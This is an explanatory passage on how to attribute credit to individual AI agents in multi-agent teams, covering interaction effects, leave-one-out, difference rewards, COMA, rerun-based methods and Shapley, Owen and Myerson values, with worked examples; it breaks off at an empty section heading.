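# Attributing credit to one AI agent when outcomes depend on its partners

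## One team score, several agents

Credit attribution is the problem of working out how much each member of a team contributed to a shared result. It arises in AI systems where several agents divide up a job and hand work to one another. For example, an automated trading team may contain analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, each run by a language model. If the team loses money, the loss is a single figure for the whole team. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that a fault in one agent can surface in another's decision. The agent that placed a bad order may therefore not be the one that went wrong.

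An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, whether a program, a robot or a person. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) allow a policy to involve chance and to adapt over time, and they count agents as teammates if they share an objective, even when some also have their own aims. A partner is any other agent on the same team. The team score is a single number that measures what the whole team achieved, such as the share of tasks solved or the points won in a game.

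### The agent and the model inside it

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software that selects what the model sees, carries out its actions and stops the run. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, therefore define an agent as one model paired with one harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of an agent as a test of both together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another.

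In a team, the agent also has a role, a prompt that describes the role, and perhaps tools that its partners lack. Two copies of one model are two agents if one is instructed to plan and the other to check. If the checker gets a low credit score, the model may be weak, the prompt may be badly written, or the team may not have needed a checker.

### Two questions about the same agent

People who ask for an agent's share of the credit may want to know what it contributed to a particular team, or how good it is across the teams it might join. An engineer repairing an existing system needs the first answer, while a buyer who will use the agent with unfamiliar partners needs the second, which has to cover a range of teams, most of which don't exist yet.

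The answers can differ widely. Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with one another. Mirsky and colleagues report that joint training often produces good team performance but poor performance with unfamiliar teammates. An agent that its own team can't do without might therefore be nearly useless to another team.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that a solo score doesn't measure how a model treats its teammates, and a team score doesn't show who did what. Their benchmark has 240 tasks. Each model first attempts a task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves there count towards its score as a teammate. It then does the task twice in a team, once with a scripted teammate that behaves well and once with that teammate causing trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut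 or holding back a key fact. Across 19 models, the troublesome teammate lowered scores by 20.2 to 46.6 points. General capability predicted much of the result, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points.

This is good evidence that teamwork takes something beyond solo ability. It is more relevant to the buyer's question than to the engineer's, and even for the buyer it covers only the scripted teammate and up to three live models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B). The ranking might differ with other partners.

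### The part of a score that belongs to a pair

A small formula shows why. Suppose that every agent under test plays once with every partner. The team score of agent i with partner j is then

score(i, j) = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij

Here m is the average over all pairings, a_i is agent i's average minus m, and b_j is the same difference for partner j. The interaction term, g_ij, is the amount by which this pair does better or worse than one would expect from its members' averages.

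Take two agents and two partners.

| | Partner X | Partner Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Both agents average 6, so a_A and a_B are zero. Partner X is worth +2 and partner Y −2. We would therefore expect A and X to score 8 together, but they score 10, so their interaction term is +2. Of their 10 points, 6 are the general average, 2 belong to X, and 2 belong to the combination. We could give those last 2 to A for suiting X, give them to X for suiting A, or give one point to each. Nothing in the four scores favors one of these splits over the others, and in this sense credit is not unique.

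The ranking of A and B can change too. If A meets X with probability p, its expected score is 2 + 8p, while B's is always 6, so A does better on average only when it meets X more than half the time. If p = 0.75, A averages 8. Recalculating the formula with those weights gives m = 7, a_A = +1 and a_B = −1, although neither agent has changed. So the terms meant to describe individual agents also depend on the partner pool, meaning the set of partners in the test and how often each appears.

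Other fields have long used this decomposition. *Griffing's Methods Comparison for General and Specific Combining Ability in Cucumber* describes the plant breeders' version. A line's average over all its crosses is its general combining ability, and a single cross's departure from the value expected from its parents' averages is their specific combining ability. Psychologists use the social relations model, which splits one person's liking for another into a general average, the first person's tendency to like people, the second person's tendency to be liked, and something particular to the two. *ARRMA*, a paper that builds on this model, states that these parts can't be estimated separately if two people meet only each other. The same applies to two AI agents that always work together, however many times they run.

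The cleanest figures on the size of the interaction are for models and harnesses, where the harness takes the place of the partner. Wang and colleagues ran each pairing of five models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. On average across four task areas, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction (how well a particular model and harness fit together) for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

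*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, and two of the models are real examples of agents A and B. Under the harness Claude Code, Kimi-K3 scored 60.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64.8. Under OpenCode, Kimi-K3 scored 69.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.2, so their order reversed. The scores also show how much an interaction term depends on which other models are compared. GLM-5.3-Flash scored about 4.6 points above expectation under the harness Goose, but that surplus shrinks to about 1.9 if Qwen3.8-27B, which did very badly under Goose, is left out.

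Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so an apparent interaction may be luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on a set of hard coding tasks, harness swaps and simple reruns each changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median. Only repeated runs of the same pairing can distinguish an interaction from luck.

When agents talk to one another, even a single score for each pair may be too coarse, because the result can depend on which agent speaks first. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had two models solve mazes together. The strong model o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In a sample exchange that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's way of describing the maze and gave up mapping the whole maze. Agents also differ in how much their results depend on their partner. In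 *PAC-BENCH* (2026), a test of collaboration under privacy rules, GPT-5.1 did well with every partner model, while other models' results varied more with the partner. This was apparently because GPT-5.1 tended to propose a structure for the solution early on.

### Three kinds of task

The interaction depends on the task as well as the agents, because tasks combine individual efforts in different ways. In some tasks, the team's output is the sum of its members' contributions, as when agents work through separate piles of documents. In others, the best member determines the result. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such arrangement, in which agents work without contact and the system returns the first successful attempt. In a third kind of task, the weakest member determines the result, because one failure ruins the whole output.

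Suppose that three agents each succeed 75% of the time, independently of one another. If their contributions add up, the team completes 2.25 pieces of work on average. If one success is enough, the team succeeds about 98% of the time. If all three must succeed, it succeeds 42% of the time, the same figure Anthropic calculates for a single agent that must succeed on all three of its attempts. Making one agent perfect helps the team by an amount that depends on how the agents' results combine. The additive team gains a quarter of a piece of work on average, the team that needs one success gains less than 2 percentage points, and the team that needs all three gains 14.

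In the game used in *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), the team's result depends almost entirely on its weaker player. One player sees a bomb but has no manual, and the other has the manual but cannot see the bomb. Even a player who reads the manual perfectly cannot make up for a partner who misdescribes the wires. Nine out of ten human pairs defused an entry-level bomb in real time, but no model from the five families tested did. A team score of zero does not show which of the two players fell short.

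### A table for three agents

Most real tasks mix these patterns, and so does the following example, which can be worked out by hand. Three new agents, again called A, B and C, search a program for bugs, and the team score is the number of different bugs they find. A coalition is any subset of the team, treated as its own team, and v is its score.

| Coalition | Score |
|---|---|
| none | v(none) = 0 |
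| A | v(A) = 8 |
| B | v(B) = 5 |
| C | v(C) = 1 |
| A and B | v(AB) = 10 |
| A and C | v(AC) = 8 |
| B and C | v(BC) = 6 |
| A, B and C | v(ABC) = 10 |

The full team finds 10 bugs. That is more than the 8 its best member, A, finds alone, but fewer than the solo total of 14 because the agents find some of the same bugs. Three of B's five bugs are also among A's eight, so A and B together find 10 instead of 13, an interaction effect of −3. C's only bug is one that A finds and B misses, so C adds one bug when working with B and none when working with A.

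People can agree on all eight scores and still disagree about how much credit each agent deserves. A and B both found the three shared bugs, and either would have found them without the other. Whether C contributes anything depends on whether A is on the team.

### Three choices behind every credit score

To turn such a table into one number per agent, someone has to choose which partners are present, what the agent is compared with, and what is measured. In the general form given by Lu and colleagues, an agent's credit is a weighted sum of the changes in score that result from altering that agent, taken over different states of the rest of the team. The weights, the alteration and the score can all be chosen. They conclude that a credit score depends on the question it is meant to answer and is not a universal measure of importance.

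The main methods differ in which partners they use to evaluate the agent. Leave-one-out compares only the full team's scores with and without the agent. The Shapley value averages the change in score when the agent joins, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Cross-play tests the agent with partners from outside its usual team.

An agent's baseline is what it is compared with, which may be no agent at all, an idle agent, a default action or another model in the same role. The choice of baseline can greatly change how much credit an agent gets. If the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, is removed, the system may not run at all, which makes the orchestrator look all-important. If a cheaper model takes over the same role, the score may hardly change. In teams that work through language, removing an agent also affects its partners. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026),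 in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a rerun without one agent changes what the remaining agents read and therefore what they write. The difference in score then includes the effect of their changed behaviour as well as the missing work.

The same behavior can count as a failure or a near success, depending on the measure. In Wu and colleagues' negotiation tasks, the leading models fully passed only 14% of the tests because they tended to give in when a teammate pressed for a larger share. The deals they accepted still preserved most of the value available to both sides, so the models score much higher on joint points than on firmness.

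Jiang and colleagues assign credit from a single recorded run, without any reruns, by tracing which statements led to the final answer. This does not avoid the choices, because the method still requires working out which sets of agents would have been enough to support the answer, and it needs a marking scheme that gives each part of the answer a weight. They also grant that different analysts may draw different maps of what supported what from the same record, although the resulting credit came out similar in their experiments.

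## Comparing with what would have happened without the agent

The most direct way to find out what an agent adds is to run the team without it. Leave-one-out is the full team's score minus the score of the same team without the agent. In the bug-hunting example, subtracting the score of the remaining pair from the full team's 10 gives these credits:

- A gets 10 − 6 = 4
- B gets 10 − 8 = 2
- C gets 10 − 10 = 0

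These credits sum to 6, although the team found 10 bugs. Two agents found each of the other four bugs (A and B both found three, and A and C both found one). No agent gets credit for these four, because the team would still have found them if any one agent had been absent. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives the general rule that, when a score adds up the values of distinct items, an agent's marginal contribution to the rest of the team is the total value of the items it alone secures.

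The method correctly measures how much a team would lose by dropping one agent, but two agents' scores can't simply be added to get the loss from dropping both. A scores 4 and C scores 0, but a team without either would lose five bugs, because it would also lose the one that A and C share.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that two identical agents each score 10 alone and 10 together. Each gets 10 − 10 = 0, so the score can't distinguish a capable backup from an agent that does nothing. Dropping both agents because of their zeros would lose all 10 points. Such pairs also occur in real teams. Lu and colleagues ran a team in which two agents had the same role, and most of its members got leave-one-out scores near zero.

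Suppose two agents score 10 together and 0 alone, because one holds a locked file and the other holds the key. Each gets a credit of 10 − 0 = 10. Each credit correctly measures how much the score would drop without that agent, but the credits can't be shares of the result, because they sum to 20 and the team scored only 10.

The size of the error follows from the definition. For two agents,

credit of A + credit of B = v(AB) + [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)]

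The term in brackets is their interaction effect, which is −10 for the identical agents and +10 for the file and the key. Leave-one-out includes the whole interaction effect in each agent's credit, so the total credit is wrong by exactly that amount.

### Difference rewards

Researchers developed these comparisons largely to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The simplest way to reward a team is to give every agent the team's score. But then a partner's mistake can lower an agent's reward even if the agent did something useful at the same moment.

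*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early paper on the problem, proposes subtracting the part of the score that the agent had no hand in. The resulting difference reward for agent i is

D_i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with i's action replaced by a default)

where G is the team score. Suppose that an agent's good move adds 1 point while its partners' mistakes cost 5. With the team score as its reward, the agent sees a change of −4. The difference reward is +1, because the partners' mistakes appear in both terms and cancel.

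The subtraction also keeps the agent's interests in line with the team's. The agent's own action doesn't appear in the second term, so a change of action that raises D_i raises the team score by the same amount. If the default is for the agent to be absent, D_i is leave-one-out applied to a single action. This reward was originally called "wonderful life", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

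In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer tested a new variant of the wonderful life reward and an "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with the average over the actions it might have taken. Both did better than their earlier rewards, which had already beaten the shared team score. In *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008), Agogino and Tumer plotted candidate rewards for simulated rovers whose movements sometimes went wrong. This method identified good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations.

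### COMA's baseline

Difference rewards have two practical drawbacks. Someone has to calculate a score for events that didn't happen, usually with a simulator and once per agent, and choose the default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduces COMA, a method designed to avoid both. COMA trained teams of units to fight battles in StarCraft, a video game that can't easily be rewound to try another move.

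COMA first trains a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the team will collect from now on, given the state of the game and every agent's current action. The critic is needed only in training, so it can use more information than any one agent has. To assess one agent, COMA holds the partners' actions fixed and gets the critic's estimate for each action the agent could have taken. For example, the estimates might be 10 for attacking, 6 for moving and 2 for stopping.

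The next step is to average these estimates, weighting each by the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action. If the agent attacks half the time, moves 30% of the time and stops 20% of the time, the average is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2

This average is the counterfactual baseline. Subtracting it from the estimate for the action actually taken gives the agent's advantage: +2.8 if it attacked, −1.2 if it moved and −5.2 if it stopped. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In symbols,

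A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) Q(s, (u′, partners' actions))

where Q is the critic's estimate, s is the state, u is the joint action, and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′ with their probabilities π_i(u′). The calculation has the same form as the aristocrat utility, and it needs neither a default action nor extra simulations.

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that also had a central critic but used an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the current state. COMA won a larger share of its battles on all four maps (87%, 81%, 82% and 47%, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%), though the confidence intervals overlap on three of them. Its lead was much larger over teams whose members each learned with their own critic.

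However, the advantage can't measure how good an agent is. The three advantages in the example average zero when weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, and the same is true for any agent. An agent that always attacks has a baseline of 10 and an advantage of 0, even if attacking is the best possible choice. COMA compares an action with the agent's own average behavior, which is enough to improve the agent but not to rank it against another one.

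COMA's critic can also be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. Testing every alternative instead of using the critic takes many evaluations, as *Look Back* (2026) shows in a one-step game where each agent had 20 alternatives. With 20 agents, one round took 21 evaluations for difference rewards, 61 for the paper's own method and 401 for COMA. With the same total number of evaluations, the paper's method beat COMA at every team size. It also beat difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents, though not clearly with 60. COMA did badly here partly because it used real evaluations, which its critic was designed to avoid.

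Researchers still use default actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) deals with continuous actions such as steering angles, which can't be listed individually. Its default is an action drawn at random from the agent's past experience, so the standard of comparison changes as the agent learns.

### Training teams of language models

A language model's action can be an entire message, and nobody can list every message it might have written. One response is to have a language model assign the credit. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one as the critic, dividing the team's reward among agents in simulated foraging, warehouse and space tasks. They report much better results than earlier methods. *CANTANTE* (2026) applies a similar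 idea to teams made of language models. A model reads several runs of the same query, each with differently configured agents, and gives every agent a credit between −1 and +1.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) returned to leave-one-out in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. They trained a Thinker, which reasons about a mathematics problem, together with a Solver, which reads that reasoning and answers. The Thinker's reward is the pair's result minus the result when the Solver works from the problem alone. If the pair succeeds but the Solver would have succeeded anyway, the Thinker gets nothing, whereas under a shared reward it would have been rewarded for the success.

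On the benchmark MATH500, this training beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models in the main comparison. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the competition set AMC23, three models scored 10 to 15 points higher than with the shared reward, and one scored 12.5 points lower. Each score comes from a single run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so 12.5 points is five problems. These results are reasonable evidence that separate credit can help, but they don't show that it helps reliably.

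Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, adapted the idea behind COMA's baseline to whole messages. Their method, C3, returns the team to the moment before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. This works because agents that communicate only through text can be restarted from a complete record of that text. If something outside the record affects what follows, such as a website that has since changed, the record no longer guarantees an accurate restart.

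Chen and colleagues also tested how well a critic predicts the results of reruns. In a two-agent team, they ranked alternative messages using 16 reruns of each and used that ranking as a reference. C3 with four reruns had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of only 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with a method that gave every decision in a run the same score.

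*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that C3's reruns take more compute as runs get longer and include more messages. A model can predict the result of a rerun instead, but another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), argues that such estimates are only proxies until someone checks them against real restarts.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random draws in the real run and the alternative to reduce the effect of luck on such comparisons. The technique requires that tools return the same result every time or that their results be stored and reused.

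### The baseline decides the answer

In training, the choice of default mainly affects how noisy learning is. Suppose C can submit either of two reports, and the team would score 10 with one and 11 with the other. Subtracting 9, 10 or 12 from both scores leaves the better report one point ahead. Any baseline that doesn't depend on C's own action moves C's learning in the same direction on average, but a poor one adds more noise.

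Our estimate of what C is worth depends mostly on the baseline we choose. Suppose the team with C scores 10, as before, and we try three things in C's place.

| In C's place | Team score | C's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A clumsy default agent | 9 | +1 |
| A stronger agent | 12 | −2 |

The clumsy agent might send A a false alarm that makes the team miss a bug, and the stronger one might find two bugs that A and B both miss. C does the same work in all three comparisons, but its credit is 0 for someone deciding whether to pay for a third agent, +1 for someone whose system would otherwise fall back on the clumsy default agent, and −2 for someone who could hire the stronger agent at the same price.

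A negative credit can therefore mean either that the agent does damage or that it does useful work but a better candidate exists. Only comparing the agent with an empty place can show damage, and here C's credit in that comparison is zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that deleting an agent's message, when later agents would have read it, shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, and that more reruns don't shrink the shift. The alternatives keep their order, but the shift differs from one point in the run to another, so a planner's credit and a checker's credit may not be comparable. A method that works well for training each agent can therefore still rank the agents wrongly.

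### Should the partners be allowed to react?

When we remove an agent, we also have to decide what its partners do next. Suppose a scout tells a runner which of two doors is open. The runner goes through it and the team scores 10. If we delete the scout's message to measure its value, the result depends on what we assume the runner does without it.

| What the runner does without the message | Team score | Scout's credit |
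|---|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded steps | 10 | 0 |
| Follows its current policy and guesses a door | 5 on average | 5 |
| Learns to try both doors, losing a point for time | 9 | 1 |
| Does nothing, because we erase everything the message affected | 0 | 10 |

Repeating the recorded steps makes sense if the agents act at the same moment, because they couldn't have reacted to each other. It gives absurd results for agents that talk, because a message usually affects the score only through what the partner does. Here, repeating the steps sends the runner to the correct door even though it has no way of knowing which one it is.

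If the runner keeps its current policy, the scout's credit is 5, which measures what would be lost if the scout failed tomorrow. An operator planning for breakdowns would use this number. If the runner learns a new policy, the credit falls to 1, which measures how much a scout is needed in the long run, after someone has redesigned the team. A designer deciding whether to include a scout in the next version would use the 1. When the partners adapt as well as possible, the agent's credit cannot rise, because the team without the agent does at least as well as it did under their old policies.

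The last row of the table follows the definition in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), which sets to zero everything that the agent's state affects and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. With this definition, nobody has to predict how the others would have reacted, but the scout gets credit for the runner's work as well as its own.

COMA lies between the first two rows. It keeps the partners' actions fixed at the moment the agent acts, but the critic's estimate covers what everyone does afterwards under their current policies. C3 fixes only what came before the message and lets the partners respond freely. Jiang and colleagues object to the changed replies in reruns, but Chen and colleagues want to measure them. They disagree more about the question than the method, since Jiang and colleagues want to explain the answer that a particular run produced,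 while Chen and colleagues want to know what another message would have led to.

Responding and adapting are hard to tell apart in language models. For example, a coding agent that finds no plan in its instructions may write one itself without being retrained.

### Removing an agent or replacing it

Removing an agent can leave a team that nobody would deploy, or one that can't run at all, as with the orchestrator. Li and colleagues define no removal score for their Solver because the team can't produce a final answer without it. One workaround is to assign a score of zero to any team that can't run. Lu and colleagues point out that this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its part in keeping the system running.

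Replacing the agent with another model avoids this problem. The new model takes over the same role, with the same prompt, tools and connections, so the team still runs, and the difference in score reflects a change that somebody might really make. The alternatives in C3 are even more realistic, since each is a message that the same agent could have written in the same situation.

However, replacement measures the agent only relative to its substitute. An easily replaced orchestrator gets low credit, which is useful for choosing a model for the role but misleading for deciding whether to keep the role. Removing the agent is still the right test for that decision, provided that the team can run without it.

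A substitute's score also depends on how well it works with the partners. They may have prompts written around C or may have trained with it, so a more capable model could score worse in C's place simply because it fits badly. C's credit would then partly reflect the partners' adaptation to it. Trying several substitutes shows how much the credit depends on which one is chosen, but if the partners are all adapted to C, every substitute has the same disadvantage.

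## The Shapley value, an average over all possible teams

Leave-one-out treats every agent as if it were the last to join the team, so in the bug-hunting example an agent gets no credit for a bug that a partner also finds. An agent that joined first would get credit for everything it finds. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure that gives equal weight to every position in the joining order. An agent's credit is how much it raises the score when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

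| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the order B, C, A, for example, B raises the score from 0 to 5 bugs, C raises it to 6 and A raises it to 10. The averages sum to 10 because the three additions take the score from 0 to 10 in every order.

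The general formula groups together the orders in which an agent joins the same coalition:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is agent i's Shapley value and n is the number of agents on the team. The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of agents in S, and S ∪ {i} is the coalition once i has joined, so the second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order those members, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order the agents that come after i, and n! orders altogether. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one, and 0! is 1.) For A, the calculation is

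1/3 × 8 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6

With only two agents, the formula reduces to

credit of A = v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)]

The bracketed term is the interaction effect. Leave-one-out credits each agent with all of it, while the Shapley value credits each with half. The scores don't determine how to split it, so an equal split needs a separate justification.

### The axioms

It comes from a set of conditions, or axioms, that Shapley thought a division should meet. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

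- Efficiency: the credits add up to the full team's score.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team's score is the sum of two other scores, such as its results on two tasks, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

Shapley proved that the average over joining orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Serrano points out that this is surprising because none of the axioms, except perhaps the null player axiom, has an obvious connection to marginal contributions.

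The bugs show why the axioms allow only one division of credit. We can treat each bug as a separate game, in which a coalition scores 1 if any of its members finds that bug. If only A finds it, B and C are null players and get nothing, so by efficiency A gets the whole point. If A and B both find it, C gets nothing and symmetry gives A and B half a point each. By additivity, we can then sum the ten games. A gets 4 points for the bugs it alone finds and half a point for each of the four it shares, for a total of 6. Shapley's theorem extends this to any table of scores, because every table breaks down into simple games of a similar kind.

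Additivity has the weakest claim of the axioms to be about fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple, and Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, also denies that it reflects any fairness consideration. But in 1985 the economist Peyton Young arrived at the same value after replacing additivity and the null player axiom with a single condition, that an agent's credit should depend only on its own marginal contributions. The axioms also don't have to apply to every conceivable game, which matters to someone who cares about a single team. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that they determine a game's value even when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting that game and its subgames.

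The theorem takes the scores as given, however. Suppose a client pays only for reports with at least nine bugs, so the team score is 1 for such a report and 0 otherwise. Only coalitions that include both A and B succeed. The agents found exactly the same bugs as before, but A's share of the credit falls from 60% to 50%, B's rises from 35% to 50%, and C gets nothing.

### Identical agents and indispensable agents

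The two identical agents score 10 alone and 10 together, so whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets 5. With the locked file and the key, the agent that joins first adds nothing and the other adds 10, so each again gets 5. These shares are sensible because they add up to the result of 10, whereas leave-one-out's add up to 0 and 20. But unlike leave-one-out, they don't show that removing one agent would leave the first team's score at 10 and lower the second team's to 0.

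If we add a third identical agent to the first team, each agent joins first in a third of the orders. Each therefore gets 3.33, although the original two agents have not changed and the team still scores 10.

The effect is stronger when the duplicates depend on somebody else. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) calculates it for owners of left and right gloves, where only a pair can be sold, for one dollar. With one owner of each kind, each owner's value is 50 cents. Adding a second right-glove owner lowers the value of each right-glove owner to 16.7 cents and raises the left-glove owner's to 66.7 cents. With a third, the values are 8.3 and 75 cents. Similarly, adding two agents with copies of the key lowers the original key holder's credit from 5 to 0.83.

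*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley values for training teams of language models, partly on the grounds that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing. This is true of leave-one-out, but the Shapley value gives a perfect duplicate an equal share. The difference matters if the credits are payments. A supplier that owns one of two identical agents gets 5, and adding a copy raises its total to 6.67 without helping the team. The holder of the only key would lose by adding a copy, since two key holders together get 3.33.

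### Groups and communication links

The Owen value, which dates from 1977, removes the supplier's gain. It counts only the joining orders in which each group's members join consecutively. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it as the Shapley value applied twice, first to divide the score among the groups and then to divide each group's share among its members. If the supplier's two copies form a group, the group gets 5 and the remaining agent gets 5, the same split as before the copy was added.

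The Myerson value, also from 1977, accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. Agents can cooperate only if a chain of communication links connects them. If a coalition splits into unconnected parts, its score is the sum of what the parts achieve separately. The Myerson value is the Shapley value calculated from these adjusted scores.

Casajus compares these rules on an example in which any two of three workers can finish a job worth 1. A fourth agent does no work but can carry messages between workers 1 and 2. Worker 3 has no links.

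| Rule | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Owen value, with workers 1 and 2 as a group | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Myerson value, with workers 1 and 2 linked only through the messenger | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Casajus's compromise | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/6 |

The compromise shares the score between groups as Owen does and within each group as Myerson does.

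The messenger is a null player in the original table, yet its credit can be zero, a sixth or a third. The same is true of an AI agent that only passes on instructions. If an engineer could connect the workers directly at no cost, zero seems right. If nobody can change the links, the workers depend on the messenger, and some positive credit makes more sense.

### Coalitions that cannot run

The Shapley value needs a score for every possible team, but some teams of software agents can't run at all. Suppose that an orchestrator and two workers score 10, with each worker adding 5, and that the workers do nothing unless somebody assigns them tasks. If we score every team without the orchestrator as zero, the orchestrator gets 5 and the workers get 2.5 each. If a simple script assigns the tasks when the orchestrator is absent, and each worker then adds 4 instead of 5, the orchestrator's credit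 falls to 1 and the workers get 4.5 each, even though the full team has done nothing different. Zero is a fair score if the workers would really stand idle without the orchestrator, but it is far too low if the script is available.

Yang and colleagues replace each absent agent with a fixed baseline, such as an agent that does nothing or a frozen reference model, so that every coalition can run. They state that the credits then sum to the team's score, but this is true only if a team made up entirely of baseline agents scores zero. If that team would score 0.6 and the real team scores 0.9, the credits sum to only 0.3.

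The choice of stand-in can also change the values a lot. *Collective eXplainable AI*, a 2021 paper on Shapley values in multi-agent reinforcement learning, tried three stand-ins in simulated games, an agent that stays still and two kinds that act at random. On average, the values differed by 73.1 reward units between staying still and one of the random methods, but by only 20.5 between the two random methods. Agents that move at random do damage, for example by hitting the edge of the map or by stripping a tree of all its apples, which kills it. The paper therefore recommends the agent that stays still. That is reasonable for these games, but in a team that waits for each member to reply, an idle agent could hold up all the others.

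One could instead leave impossible coalitions out of the table. In *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, Hellman and Peretz (2018) found that when links determine which coalitions can form, the axioms single out one value only if every agent is linked to every other or the links form a ring.

Suppose A and C can communicate only through B, so A and C can't form a team without B. Four joining orders remain. If we average over the two that start at an end of the line (A, B, C and C, B, A), the credits for A, B and C are 6, 3.5 and 0.5, as before. If we average over the two that start in the middle (B, A, C and B, C, A), the credits are 4.5, 5 and 0.5. Both answers satisfy all four axioms, and so does any weighted average of them. Many AI systems are lines like this, in which each agent passes its work to the next, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't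 determine how much credit each of their agents should get.

Myerson's rule gives a single answer here, but only by scoring A and C together as 8 + 1 = 9. The two would actually find 8 different bugs, because C's only bug is also one of A's.

### The cost, and how sampling reduces it

A team of n agents has 2^n coalitions, counting the empty one, so three agents have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Each coalition may also need several runs, because language models' results vary from run to run.

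Shapley describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth when the players arrive in random order. Averaging the player's contributions over a random sample of joining orders therefore estimates the value with less computation than using every order. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the bug-hunting example, 100 random orders would give a standard error of 0.15 for B's credit of 3.5, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

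Sampling saves little on small teams. For ten agents, 100 orders can involve up to 612 different coalitions, more than half of the full table, while for twenty agents they involve at most 1,742 out of more than a million. The number of orders needed for a given accuracy depends on how much an agent's contribution varies from one coalition to another. An agent that matters only alongside one rare combination of partners is therefore hard to assess, because few sampled orders will include that combination.

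### Shapley values in reinforcement learning

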